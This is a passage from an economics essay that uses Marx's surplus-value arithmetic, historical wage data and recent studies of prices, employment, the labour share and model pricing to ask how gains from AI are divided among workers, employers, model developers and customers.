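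| 2 | 2 hours | 6 hours | 300% | 12 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 7 hours | 700% | 28 |
| 8 | ½ hour | 7½ hours | 1,500% | 60 |

The first doubling of productivity adds two hours of surplus labour, the second adds one, and the third adds half an hour. Marx also considered an extreme case in which necessary labour is already a thousandth of the day. In an 8-hour day that is about 29 seconds, so even a thousandfold rise in productivity would add less than half a minute of surplus labour. He concluded that the more employers have already reduced necessary labour, the more sharply they must raise productivity to gain anything further.

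That conclusion depends heavily on counting in labour time. The last column shows that the goods going to the employer more than double at every step, so an employer who cares about what profits will buy has no reason to lose interest. Marx noted that he was leaving this increase in goods aside. Without the labour theory of value, his result holds only for the employer's share, which rises from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% and cannot pass 100%, however good AI becomes.

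The employer's gain also depends on how much of the day workers already need to earn back the wage. If they need 6 hours of an 8-hour day, a doubling of productivity frees 3 hours for the employer, but if they need only 2, it frees 1. For this reason, Marx expected the same improvement to be worth different amounts in different countries. Cheaper goods would then bring employers the largest gains where wages still absorb most of what workers produce.

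The employer could instead use the gain to shorten the working day. After the first doubling, a 6-hour day would still provide 4 hours of surplus labour, as the 8-hour day did before. Marx thought that employers would insist on the full day because they would always want more surplus.

### What is in the basket now

The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). If we treat that spending as the basket, and again assume that the basket takes 4 hours of an 8-hour day, we can calculate how much of the day each kind of spending takes.

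| Spending | Share of the total | Minutes of necessary labour | Minutes freed if AI halved the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 33.9% | 81 | 41 |
| Transport | 16.5% | 40 | 20 |
| Food | 13.0% | 31 | 16 |
| Health care | 7.9% | 19 | 9 |
| Everything else | 28.7% | 69 | 34 |

Housing includes utilities, furniture and household supplies, but about $17,600 of the $27,790 goes on shelter, mostly rent and the costs of owning a home. "Everything else" is harder to cheapen than it looks because nearly half of it is personal insurance and pensions, mainly retirement contributions.

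Today's AI models work best on text, code, images and sound. The closest spending categories are entertainment, education and reading, which together make up 7% of spending. If AI halved the cost of all three, it would free about 8 minutes a day. To free more, it would have to lower costs for suppliers in the bigger categories. In health care, for example, two-thirds of household spending goes on insurance. AI can cut an insurer's paperwork, but premiums also pay for doctors, nurses and drugs.

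These weights are a rough guide to Marx's basket because they average over all households, including pensioners and the rich. The best-paid fifth of households accounts for 39% of all spending, so the weights lean towards what well-off people buy. They also measure spending instead of labour time. Part of a tenant's rent pays for the land under the building, and since nobody produces land, higher productivity cannot make it cheaper to produce.

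The same figures are a first test of the fixed basket. Average household spending rose by 4.3% between 2024 and 2025, while consumer prices rose by 2.6%, so households bought about 1.7% more. Under Engels's rule, they would have bought no more. But he was writing about the long run, and one year's figure for all households, including those that live on investments, is weak evidence about wages.

### What AI has done to prices so far

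Farming is the best precedent for AI making the goods workers buy cheaper. *LifeVal* (2026), a study of how well AI agents handle everyday tasks for consumers, cites research on how mechanisation and rising productivity made food cheaper, so households could spend less of their budget on it and more on manufactured goods and services. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) reports a similar link more recently, with producer prices rising more slowly in industries where productivity grew unusually fast than in others.

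The most direct evidence that AI might do the same comes from *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). The paper uses survey data on AI use to compare the most AI-intensive quarter of 61 private American industries with the rest. In 2022 and 2023, prices rose by about 2.3% a year in the AI-intensive group and 5.6% a year in the others. Based on each industry's own earlier path, Highfill and Samuels estimate that prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2% a year more slowly than they would otherwise have done. Labour's share of costs also fell more in those industries, for workers with and without degrees.

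A falling labour share inside the industries that adopt AI fits the early adopter's extra surplus value better than it fits Marx's second route. Prices fall in those same industries, but in Marx's account cheaper boots reduce the wage share everywhere, including in firms that never changed their methods.

It is also doubtful how much of the price difference AI caused. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so nearly half of the period had passed before most firms had used generative AI. Food and energy prices were also rising steeply in those years, which probably affected farms and factories more than the office-based industries that adopted AI quickly. Highfill and Samuels make no causal claim. They also give every industry equal weight and include what firms sell to each other, so their figure does not measure how much cheaper a household's shopping became.

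Even if we take the estimate at face value and assume that AI-intensive industries supply a fifth of workers' consumption basket, price growth 2 percentage points a year below the old path would make the whole basket about 0.8% cheaper after two years. Necessary labour would then fall by about 2 minutes in every 4 hours.

More recent evidence points the other way, because building AI takes materials and equipment that other buyers also want. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the data-centre boom has raised the price of memory chips. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. They judge that these increases were large enough to raise the overall inflation rate, while AI's effect on national productivity was still small. In August, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2026) added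 utilities to the list. Households devote 6% of their spending to utilities and fuel, nearly as much as to entertainment, education and reading combined.

Federal Reserve economists mostly expect this to change. Irwin's *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (2026) reports that Cook expects productivity gains to bring modest relief from inflation within a few years. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) calls such relief "possible, not yet evident". The industry figures end in 2023, and Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis by June 2026, so neither source covers much of what firms have done with the latest agents.

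Rising prices do not refute Marx on their own, because he assumed that the value of money stays the same. In the *Grundrisse* he imagined productivity doubling in wheat and in gold mining at once. A bushel of wheat then takes half as much labour to grow, but it still costs 13 shillings, since the gold in a shilling also takes half as much labour to mine. To see past inflation, we can divide the cost of the basket by the money value that an hour of work adds:

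*N* = cost of the daily basket / value added per hour

If a day's basket costs $200 and an hour of work adds $50, necessary labour is 4 hours. If the cost of the basket then rises by 3% and value added per hour by 5%, necessary labour falls to about 3 hours and 55 minutes, even though the basket costs more. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, so the value of labour power may well have been falling. But Carollo and colleagues trace most of the pickup in productivity to causes older than generative AI, so little of any such fall is due to AI.

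The money figures also leave out what AI does for people at home. *LifeVal* tests agents on tasks such as filing taxes, managing money and arranging repairs, most of which households do for themselves. An agent that saves a worker three hours on a tax return makes the worker better off, but it doesn't make the basket cheaper unless the worker used to pay an accountant. If the basket costs the same, the employer has no saving to take out of wages. The worker keeps the three hours, at least until the employer finds a way to fill them with work.

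### If housing and personal services stay expensive

Building, nursing, teaching and cutting hair involve physical work or personal attention that a model on a screen cannot supply by itself. Suppose that AI leaves the cost of housing, health care, education and personal care unchanged. Together these make up 44.9% of household spending. If AI halved the cost of everything else, necessary labour would fall from 4 hours to about 2 hours and 54 minutes. Even if everything else became free, including the pension contributions, necessary labour would not fall below about 1 hour and 48 minutes, however capable the models became.

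Progress towards the floor would slow down, because goods that get cheaper take up a smaller share of the basket. After the halving, the four categories whose prices did not fall would account for 62% of the basket instead of 45%, and halving the other prices again would save only half as many minutes. Food's share has already shrunk in this way. The 20% cut in food prices that Engels imagined took 15% off the cost of living, because the worker in his example spent three-quarters of the wage on food. The same cut would take 2.6% off the spending of an average American household today.

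Housing may also become more expensive. With the 2025 weights, a 10% rise in housing costs cancels out a 5% fall in the cost of everything else. Average spending on rented homes rose by 10.8% in 2025, although this partly reflects how many households rent and which homes they choose, as well as rent levels. If landlords can raise rents whenever tenants have money left over, cheaper software and insurance will benefit landlords more than employers or workers.

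Marx gives an example in which more expensive food raises necessary labour from 6 hours to 8 in a 12-hour day, cutting surplus labour from 6 hours to 4. The employer can recover the lost surplus labour by extending the day to 14 hours, and can restore the old rate of surplus value by extending it to 16.

Marx thought that something like this had happened in England between 1799 and 1815, when food prices rose so fast that money wages went up but bought less. The economists Edward West and David Ricardo assumed that the rate of surplus value had fallen. Marx replied that it had risen, because people were working longer and harder. Employers today whose staff need higher pay to cover the rent have the same reason to want longer hours, or more work in each hour.

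## Displacement, bargaining and labour's share of income

Cheaper goods raise surplus value only if wages fall behind productivity, and workers have reason to resist that. How far they succeed depends largely on how easily they could find another job and how easily the employer could find another worker. Marx thought that machinery strengthens employers' position by putting people out of work. If he was right, AI could help employers even in trades where it does not make goods cheaper.

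### How bargaining divides a gain

In chapter 17, Marx gives the example of a 12-hour working day that produces six shillings of value, of which the worker gets four. Productivity then rises, so the worker's usual goods cost three shillings instead of four. The wage can settle anywhere between three and four shillings. Marx mentions 3s 8d, 3s 6d and 3s 2d, and the other columns are calculated from those wages.

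| Daily wage | Part of the saved shilling the worker keeps | What the wage buys | Surplus value | *s/v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s | all | 33% more | 2s | 50% |
| 3s 8d | two-thirds | 22% more | 2s 4d | 64% |
| 3s 6d | half | 17% more | 2s 6d | 71% |
| 3s 2d | one-sixth | 6% more | 2s 10d | 89% |
| 3s | none | the same | 3s | 100% |

The three middle surpluses are a shilling higher in the English text. That must be a mistake, because wage and surplus have to add up to six shillings.

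Suppose that the basket took *N* hours to produce before the change and takes *N′* hours after it, and that workers keep a fraction *b* of the saving. The wage is then worth

*N′* + *b*(*N* − *N′*)

hours of labour. Technology sets *N* and *N′*, and bargaining sets *b*. In the earlier example of an 8-hour day, where AI cut necessary labour from 4 hours to 3.6, the rate of surplus value reaches only about 111%, instead of 122%, if workers keep half the saving.

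Few employers today would cut money wages because groceries had become cheaper. They don't need to, since labour's share of income also falls when pay rises more slowly than productivity or prices.

### The reserve of unemployed

In chapter 25 of *Capital*, Marx argues that the strength of workers' resistance depends mostly on how many people are looking for work. He starts with the case that suits workers best, in which employers expand without changing their methods. Each new pound of investment then hires as many people as the last, so employers eventually run short of workers and wages rise. But wages cannot keep rising at the expense of surplus value, because employers who earn less will invest less, which ends the shortage.

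Labour-saving machinery weakens the link between investment and hiring. In Marx's example, employers at first spend as much on wages as on equipment and materials, and later only a seventh as much. Wages fall from half of total spending to an eighth, so total spending has to quadruple to keep the wage bill the same. Marx expected the wage bill to go on growing, but more slowly than the number of people who needed a wage. He called these surplus workers the industrial reserve army, and thought its growth and shrinkage over the business cycle governed the general movement of wages.

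The reserve army of labour also helps employers extract absolute surplus value. People with jobs accept longer hours and harder work because someone else would take their place, and their extra work means employers hire fewer people from the reserve. Jiang and colleagues' finding that hours rose less with AI where vacancies were plentiful fits this account.

In his chapter on machinery, Marx added that displaced workers crowd into whatever trades they can enter and push wages there below the value of labour power. The table above leaves this case out, so it understates how badly workers can do. Marx also thought employers used machines to break strikes. He cited the engineer James Nasmyth, who told a commission on trade unions about the self-acting tools he had introduced after the engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth had cut his workforce from 1,500 to 750, and his profits had gone up.

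The threat of replacement can hold down pay without any dismissals. An insurer whose managers believe that a model could replace 40 of its 100 claims handlers can offer all 100 a smaller pay rise. Whether the handlers accept depends on other insurers. A good handler can leave if those firms are hiring, but leaving is much less attractive if they have bought the same model.

### Ricardo changes his mind about machinery

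David Ricardo had long believed that labour-saving machinery was good for everyone, apart from some inconvenience while people changed jobs. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he withdrew that opinion with regard to workers and gave an example to show why.

A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessaries that he pays out as wages. His workers produce £15,000 worth of necessaries a year. He consumes £2,000 as his profit and has £13,000 to pay wages again. One year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessaries. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages.

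In Ricardo's example, a capitalist who introduces machinery still owns £20,000 and still makes £2,000 a year, so he has no reason to regret the change. But the fund that employs workers has shrunk by 58%. Ricardo explained that he had wrongly assumed that whatever raised owners' income would also raise the total product on which workers depend. He concluded that workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

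Ricardo did not want to discourage the use of machinery. His example supposed a sudden invention, but real ones spread gradually, and owners mostly paid for them out of new savings rather than money previously spent on wages. Cheaper goods would also let owners save more, and they would eventually use those savings to hire people. He warned that if a country rejected machines, its capital would go abroad, where it would employ no workers at home. He also thought that what owners bought with their profits affected employment, since £10,000 a year spent on servants employed more people than the same sum spent on furniture and fine clothes.

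Marx was less hopeful about the savings, because he expected owners to invest them in more machinery. Several economists had claimed that a machine always frees enough capital to re-employ the workers it displaces, and he answered with the example of a carpet factory. The factory spends £3,000 a year on 100 workers and £3,000 on materials. The owner dismisses 50 workers and spends the £1,500 saved on a machine, which leaves nothing to rehire them. If the machine costs only £1,000, the remaining £500 could employ about 16 of the 50, or fewer once the owner has bought materials for them to work on.

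This argument weakens as the machine gets cheaper. If the carpet machine cost £100, the owner would have £1,400 left, enough to employ 46 of the 50 workers. A firm that replaces a clerk's work with an AI software subscription frees nearly the whole salary. It may spend the money on other staff, pass it on to customers through lower prices or keep it, and Marx's arithmetic does not determine which.

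### Does new work absorb the displaced?

The standard objection to Marx and Ricardo is that economies have repeatedly created new work for displaced people. Economists now often argue that a technology first takes over tasks that people used to do, but also makes the economy richer and creates new tasks at which people are better than machines. Even those who hold this view accept that the adjustment can be slow.

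Marx accepted part of the objection, since more looms need more cotton, coal and iron, and he acknowledged that machinery had greatly increased the number of miners. By his own figures, employment in British cotton factories rose from about 379,000 in 1857 to 452,000 in 1861, then fell to 401,000 in 1868. He emphasised the fall, although it came after the American Civil War had cut off much of the industry's cotton. He replied that new investment hires displaced workers only after a delay, and usually into worse jobs, because their skill is worth little outside their old trade.

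Both sides can therefore accept that new work appears, but they disagree about how long that takes and whether workers then recover their share of the gains. Britain's industrial revolution is the obvious case for testing both questions.

### Engels' pause

When Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845, British output had been growing for decades and wages had barely changed. Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) named the period after him. Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, he estimates, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

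| Period | Growth in output per worker, per year | Growth in real wage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its earlier level by 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%, and the rate of profit roughly doubled.

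Marx wrote in 1867 that real wages never rise in proportion to productivity. From 1780 to 1840, real wages fell by 23% relative to productivity, which looks like his prediction. From 1840 to 1900, they rose by 17% relative to productivity, which contradicts it. Wages were starting to rise faster than productivity around the time he was writing.

Allen explains both halves with a growth model in which people save out of profits and rents. The inventions of the industrial revolution created demand for more capital than Britain had, so owners of capital earned high returns and reinvested much of them. Once the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, around mid-century, further investment raised wages along with output. Marx also thought that high profits funded accumulation, but he expected it to keep replacing workers, while in Allen's model it eventually makes them scarcer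 and better paid.

Allen also doubted that a pool of surplus labour had held wages down, as in the economist Arthur Lewis's model of poor countries. Only 36% of British workers were in farming in 1801, against 75–80% in the countries Lewis had in mind, and the poor law paid men to stay in the countryside. British wages were also high by international standards. This is evidence against a reserve of cheap labour from the villages, but not against Marx's claim that machines themselves create a reserve of labour.

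Other historians attribute the pause in wage growth to accidents. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices, and the Corn Laws kept them high until 1846. After 1870, American grain lowered wheat prices and real wages rose. If these historians are right, cheaper food benefited workers, whereas Marx's second route, relative surplus value, would have passed the saving to their employers.

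### The dispute over the pause

Historians disagree about the figures as well as the causes. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated Allen's 46% using Allen's own method and got 39%. Estimates of how wages changed between 1780 and 1840 differ even more.

| Estimate, 1780–1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 39% |
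| Real wage, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wage, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's estimate shows no pause. But Allen and Crafts both prefer wage figures based on Feinstein's, and disagree mainly about how to adjust them for prices. Allen divided money wages by the cost of living, which shows what workers could buy. Crafts argued that for labour's share of income we should divide by the price of everything the economy produces, which shows what workers cost their employers relative to what they produced.

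Workers can produce more and keep the same share of income without being able to buy more. Suppose a weaver makes 20% more cloth and the price of cloth falls by a sixth. The day's cloth sells for the same amount as before. If the weaver's wage and the price of bread also stay the same, labour's share is unchanged, but the weaver can buy no more bread. The people who buy the cloth gain. Cotton textiles were a leading British export, so many of these buyers were foreigners. The price of British exports relative to imports nearly halved between 1801 and 1840.

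Using prices for the whole economy's output, Crafts found that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. In Allen's data it fell to 44.4%. Crafts also found that the share of profits rose from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but at the expense of landlords. He concluded that the period is not a precedent for AI taking income away from workers, partly because output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830.

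Crafts's argument weakens the case that employers took a larger share, but whichever historian is right about profits, workers' purchasing power lagged behind output for most of a lifetime. Even in his figures, output per worker rose 1.6 times as much as the real wage between 1770 and 1840. He points out that the population was growing at over 1% a year by then, which would have driven wages down in earlier centuries.

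### Young workers and the hiring slowdown

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used records from ADP, which handles payroll for many American employers, to follow jobs from the release of ChatGPT to June 2026. They found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the same age group's employment in other occupations. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

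Employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of the ranking and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths, which together produce the 19% shortfall (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Only about half of that shortfall is jobs lost since 2022, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

Firms seem to have adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left. Marx wrote that a surplus of workers can grow through dismissals or, less visibly, when newcomers find it harder to get hired. The decline in employment was greatest where people use AI to automate tasks, and in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists people.

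The next step in Marx's account, a squeeze on pay, is missing because the adjustment has so far appeared in employment and hardly at all in base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so some of a squeeze could be missed. Pay figures also leave out young people who never get the job. But the simplest explanation is that a shortage of openings for one age group in some occupations is far from a general reserve of unemployed workers, and experienced staff don't yet have much to fear from it.

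Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. It remains when they leave out technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The shortfall is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Their estimates became more sensitive to technical choices once they allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

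### Danish pay records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, recorded which workers and workplaces used AI chatbots, which the American payrolls do not show. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to government records of monthly earnings and hours, then compared how pay and hours had changed since before ChatGPT for those who adopted chatbots and those who didn't.

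They found no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result held for daily users, for people who reported large gains in productivity, and in each of the 11 occupations, including those where workers negotiate their pay individually. Denmark's young workers also lost ground in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots cut back on young workers no more than other workplaces did. This is a serious problem for the view that AI explains the American shortfall.

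Chatbots did change the work itself, which supports the objection that technology creates new tasks. About 8% of users, and 17% of those whose employers promoted the tools, said chatbots had brought them entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other parts of their job. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to affect the average, and people who move to a better job usually earn more whether or not they use a chatbot.

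In terms of the shillings table, workers who produced more for the same pay had a *b* of zero. But we don't know how much more they produced in total, or whether the extra work was worth anything to their employers. Some of it existed only because of the chatbots.

The comparison cannot detect the effect Marx would look for, in which displaced workers compete for jobs everywhere and push down pay for everyone. Adopters and non-adopters would then lose equally, and the difference between them would still be zero. The study therefore tests whether AI users gain or lose relative to their peers. It cannot rule out pressure on a whole occupation's pay, although Danish pay would have had only two years to respond. The records end in December 2024, before firms could hand long tasks to AI agents.

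### The American labour share in 2026

Output per hour in the American non-farm business sector rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Hourly compensation, including benefits, rose by 0.7% after allowing for consumer price inflation. Labour's share of the sector's output was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Among non-financial corporations, output per hour grew by 5.0% and profit per unit of output by 18.7%.

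The figures look like a small *b*, with workers' pay growing at less than a third of the rate of productivity. In manufacturing, however, output per hour fell by 0.1% while real hourly pay rose by 1.7%. Pay in an industry evidently does not depend on that industry's own productivity in the short run, which is what we would expect if factories have to compete with other employers for staff.

AI probably accounts for little of the overall pattern so far. In Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and firms holding back on hiring after the pandemic. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of the forecasting firm Oxford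 Economics points to investment in equipment and research, and to workers who have stayed in their jobs long enough to get good at them. Some of that equipment is surely for AI, so his explanation does not rule out a contribution from AI.

The timing supports Daco. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Most of the fall in the labour share also came before chatbots were available. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) compares the 2026 figures with 63.9% in early 2000, a figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share of output has declined since 1947* (2017). In the data plotted in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

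Phillips attributes the recent fall in labour's share to workers losing bargaining power since the pandemic, when employers were desperate for staff. Crosby mentions the long decline in union membership, along with technology and trade. Weaker bargaining power and declining unions both fit Marx's idea that the division of income depends on the relative strength of capital and labour, and neither requires AI. Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, told Marketplace that productivity gains should let firms pay more in the long run, which is roughly what happened in Britain after 1840.

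Britain has recently had less growth to divide. Output per hour in its market sector grew by 2.4% a year from 1997 to 2007 but by only 0.4% a year from 2009 to 2019, according to figures cited by Gerbrand Tholen and Andrew Westwood in *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem*. They argue that institutions and policy will determine who gets any gains from AI. The Danish and American results are at least compatible with that, since similar tools have so far left Danish pay unchanged, while American workers' share of income kept falling for reasons that predate them.

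### From the labour share to Marx's ratio

If we treat all compensation as *v* and the rest of output as *s*, the labour share converts directly into a rate of surplus value:

*s/v* = (1 − labour share) / labour share

A labour share of 52.7% gives a ratio of about 0.90, and the 63.9% of early 2000 gives about 0.56. In an 8-hour day, the average worker would now earn back the wage in 4 hours and 13 minutes, compared with 5 hours and 7 minutes in early 2000. For Engels' pause, the direction of change depends on whose figures are used. From 0.79 in 1800, the ratio rises to 1.25 by 1860 on Allen's figures but falls to 0.66 on Crafts's.

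The conversion is crude. The 63.9% comes from an older edition of a series that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised. According to the bureau's *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, the series also covers only about three-quarters of the economy, because it leaves out farms, government, non-profit institutions and private households.

Compensation includes the salaries of chief executives, who in Marx's scheme mostly receive surplus value. Suppose 5 points of the 52.7% are profit that firms pay out as top salaries. Then *v* is 47.7, *s* is 52.3, and the ratio is 1.10 instead of 0.90. If top salaries have grown faster than other pay, the headline share also understates how much ordinary workers have lost.

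Self-employed people are both worker and owner, so statisticians have to decide how much of their income counts as wages. Jared Bernstein, an economist who was once a self-employed musician, uses his own earnings to illustrate the problem in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*. A study published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, using data up to 2016, attributed at least a third and possibly half of the fall in the headline labour share to the bureau's method for splitting this income, and the rest to a real decline.

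Headlines that compare real pay with productivity run into the same price problem that divided Allen and Crafts, because statisticians adjust pay for consumer prices and output for the prices of what firms sell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has separated the effect of these different price indices from the effect of a falling labour share. From 1973 to 1990, pay fell behind productivity by 0.63 percentage points a year, with 0.57 coming from the price indices and only 0.09 from the falling share. From 2000 to 2015, pay fell behind by 1.13 points a year, and 0.63 of that came from the falling share. Employers therefore did not keep all of the gap between 2.4% and 0.7% in 2026.

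The biggest correction may be for worn-out equipment. Wear on machinery belongs to *c*, but the bureau's measure of output includes it, so the conversion counts it as *s*. After the economist Dean Baker subtracted it for American corporations, labour's share was 67.7% in 1947 and 67.8% in 2023, a ratio of about 0.48 in both years. Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* makes a similar adjustment for the whole economy. Even if all self-employment income counts as capital's, capital gets 31.7%, a ratio of 0.46.

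Even on Baker's measure, labour's share rose in the 1960s and 1970s and fell after 2000, but his long-run comparison does not show these changes. The comparison also ends in 2023, before most of the spending on AI data centres. The chips in these centres lose value within a few years, so a growing part of capital's apparent share will be spent on replacing them, and the headline figure will become a worse guide to Marx's ratio.

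## How the extra profit divides between model owners, adopting firms and customers

The labour share measures how much of the product workers receive, but not how the rest is divided. When an insurer rents a model, the gain can go to the insurer, its customers, the developer or the companies that sell chips and computing to the developer. Marx's example is simpler, with one employer and one invention, but it is easy to extend.

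### An early adopter's profit

In chapter 12 of *Capital*, Marx imagines a worker who makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses sixpence of materials, and the day's labour adds six shillings, or sixpence per article, so each sells for a shilling. The worker gets five of the six shillings and the employer keeps one. Then one employer doubles the worker's output to 24 articles a day. Ninepence an article would now cover the materials, the wage and the usual surplus, but the market price is still a shilling because everyone else uses the old method.

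If the employer could sell all 24 articles at a shilling, he would keep seven shillings a day. Marx thought the employer would have to cut the price to sell twice as many, and used tenpence in his example. The day's output then sells for 20 shillings, of which 12 pay for materials and five for the wage, leaving three, triple the employer's previous surplus. The worker's pay and hours are the same, but he now earns back the wage in 7½ hours instead of 10.

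The additional two shillings are extra surplus value, and the employer gets them whether or not workers buy the article. The employer keeps them only until rivals copy the method, which they must do to keep their customers. The price then falls to ninepence, a day's output brings in 18 shillings, and every employer's surplus is back to one shilling. If firms could copy an AI model for free, those that adopted it would profit for a while, and then their customers would get the whole saving.

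### Adding an owner who charges a fee

Marx's employer comes up with the new method himself, whereas an insurer rents its model from a developer. Suppose that someone else owns Marx's method and charges the employer a daily fee for each worker who uses it. The employer made one shilling a day per worker without the method and makes three with it when he sells at tenpence, so he will pay a fee of up to two shillings.

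The table shows what happens with different fees. The wage is five shillings in every row.

| | Price per article | Adopting firm's daily surplus | Owner's daily fee | Customers' saving per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 12d | 1s | none | none |
| One firm has the new method, no fee | 10d | 3s | none | 2d |
| One firm has it and pays the full fee | 10d | 1s | 2s | 2d |
| Every firm has it, no fee | 9d | 1s | none | 3d |
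| Every firm has it and pays the same fee | 10d | 1s | 2s | 2d |

In the last row the fee adds a penny to the cost of each article, so competition between the adopting firms can't push the price below tenpence. The method saves threepence, of which customers get twopence and the owner gets a penny. The adopting firms get only their usual shilling, as they would if the method were free. Once everyone has adopted the method, the fee affects only how the saving is divided between the owner and the customers.

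The fee could also be higher. According to *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ross, 2023), a capitalist with a monopoly on a robot can charge as much as it would cost to make the same goods without it. In Marx's example, that means each article sells for a shilling, the fee is six shillings a day and customers save nothing. The owner might still prefer a price of tenpence, because a fee of a penny an article earns more overall than threepence if more than three times as many articles sell.

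A rival method brings the limit down. Suppose a free method lets the same worker make 20 articles a day. Firms that use it can sell at about 9½d, so nobody will pay two shillings a day for the better one. In general, if a worker makes *n* articles with the owner's method and *n₀* with the best free alternative, the highest possible fee is

*F* = *V* × (*n*/*n₀* − 1)

where *V* is the wage plus the usual surplus, here six shillings. Against the old method (*n₀* = 12) this gives six shillings a day, and against the free rival (*n₀* = 20) it gives about 1s 2d. Against a free method just as good as the owner's, it gives nothing.

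If several owners sell equally good methods, they will undercut one another until the fee barely covers the cost of running the method. If that cost is fourpence per worker per day, the price of the article falls to a little over ninepence, and customers get nearly the whole saving. The owners then cannot recover what they spent on inventing the method.

### Low wages limit the fee

The formula assumes that the method helps a worker produce more. If the machine replaces workers, its price has another limit, which Marx discussed in chapter 15. One of his examples is a steam plough that does as much work in an hour, for threepence, as 66 men do for 15 shillings. He pointed out that the 15 shillings is only the men's wages. At a rate of surplus value of 100%, they add 30 shillings of value in that hour.

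A machine therefore has to be cheaper to save an employer money than to save labour. In Marx's example, a £3,000 machine replaces 150 men whose yearly wages total £3,000. The men add £6,000 of value in a year, so a machine that cost £4,000 and lasted a year would still contain less labour than it replaced. But no employer would buy it, because the men cost only £3,000. In symbols, a machine that costs *m* saves labour if *m* < *v* + *s*, but it is worth buying only if *m* < *v*.

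Employers have less reason to buy a machine when the workers it would replace earn little. Marx says that the English did not use a stone-breaking machine invented in America because English stone-breakers earned so little that the machine would have cost more. English employers still sometimes used women instead of horses to haul canal boats. By contrast, employers in parts of the woollen industry brought in machinery after the Factory Acts limited children's hours and parents refused to accept lower pay for them.

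A model developer faces the same limit on what it can charge. Suppose a claims handler on $30 an hour takes 20 minutes to write a letter, or 5 minutes to check one that a model has drafted. The model saves 15 minutes, so the insurer will pay at most $7.50 for the draft. In an office where handlers earn $6 an hour, it will pay at most $1.50.

Today's prices are usually far below these limits. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, cost $25 per million output tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. At that price, a letter of about 700 tokens costs less than two cents. But an agent that reads the whole claim file, looks up the policy and revises its own draft might use a hundred times as many tokens. The letter would then cost $1.75, which is still a bargain for the first office but more than the letter is worth to the second.

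The limit can also move as people adopt the technology. Marx noted that where displaced workers crowd into a trade and drive down its wages, machines there may no longer be worth buying. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, build a model in which the price of AI also affects wages. They assume that AI is a perfect substitute for some kinds of labour, so while firms use both, a worker's wage cannot stay above the price of the AI that does the same job. Cheaper AI then lowers the wage, while a developer that raises its price protects the pay of the workers its product competes with.

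Wages don't limit what a firm will pay for a model that does work nobody would have hired a person to do. For example, an insurer might use a model to reread every old claim for errors. The most it will pay depends on the errors the model finds.

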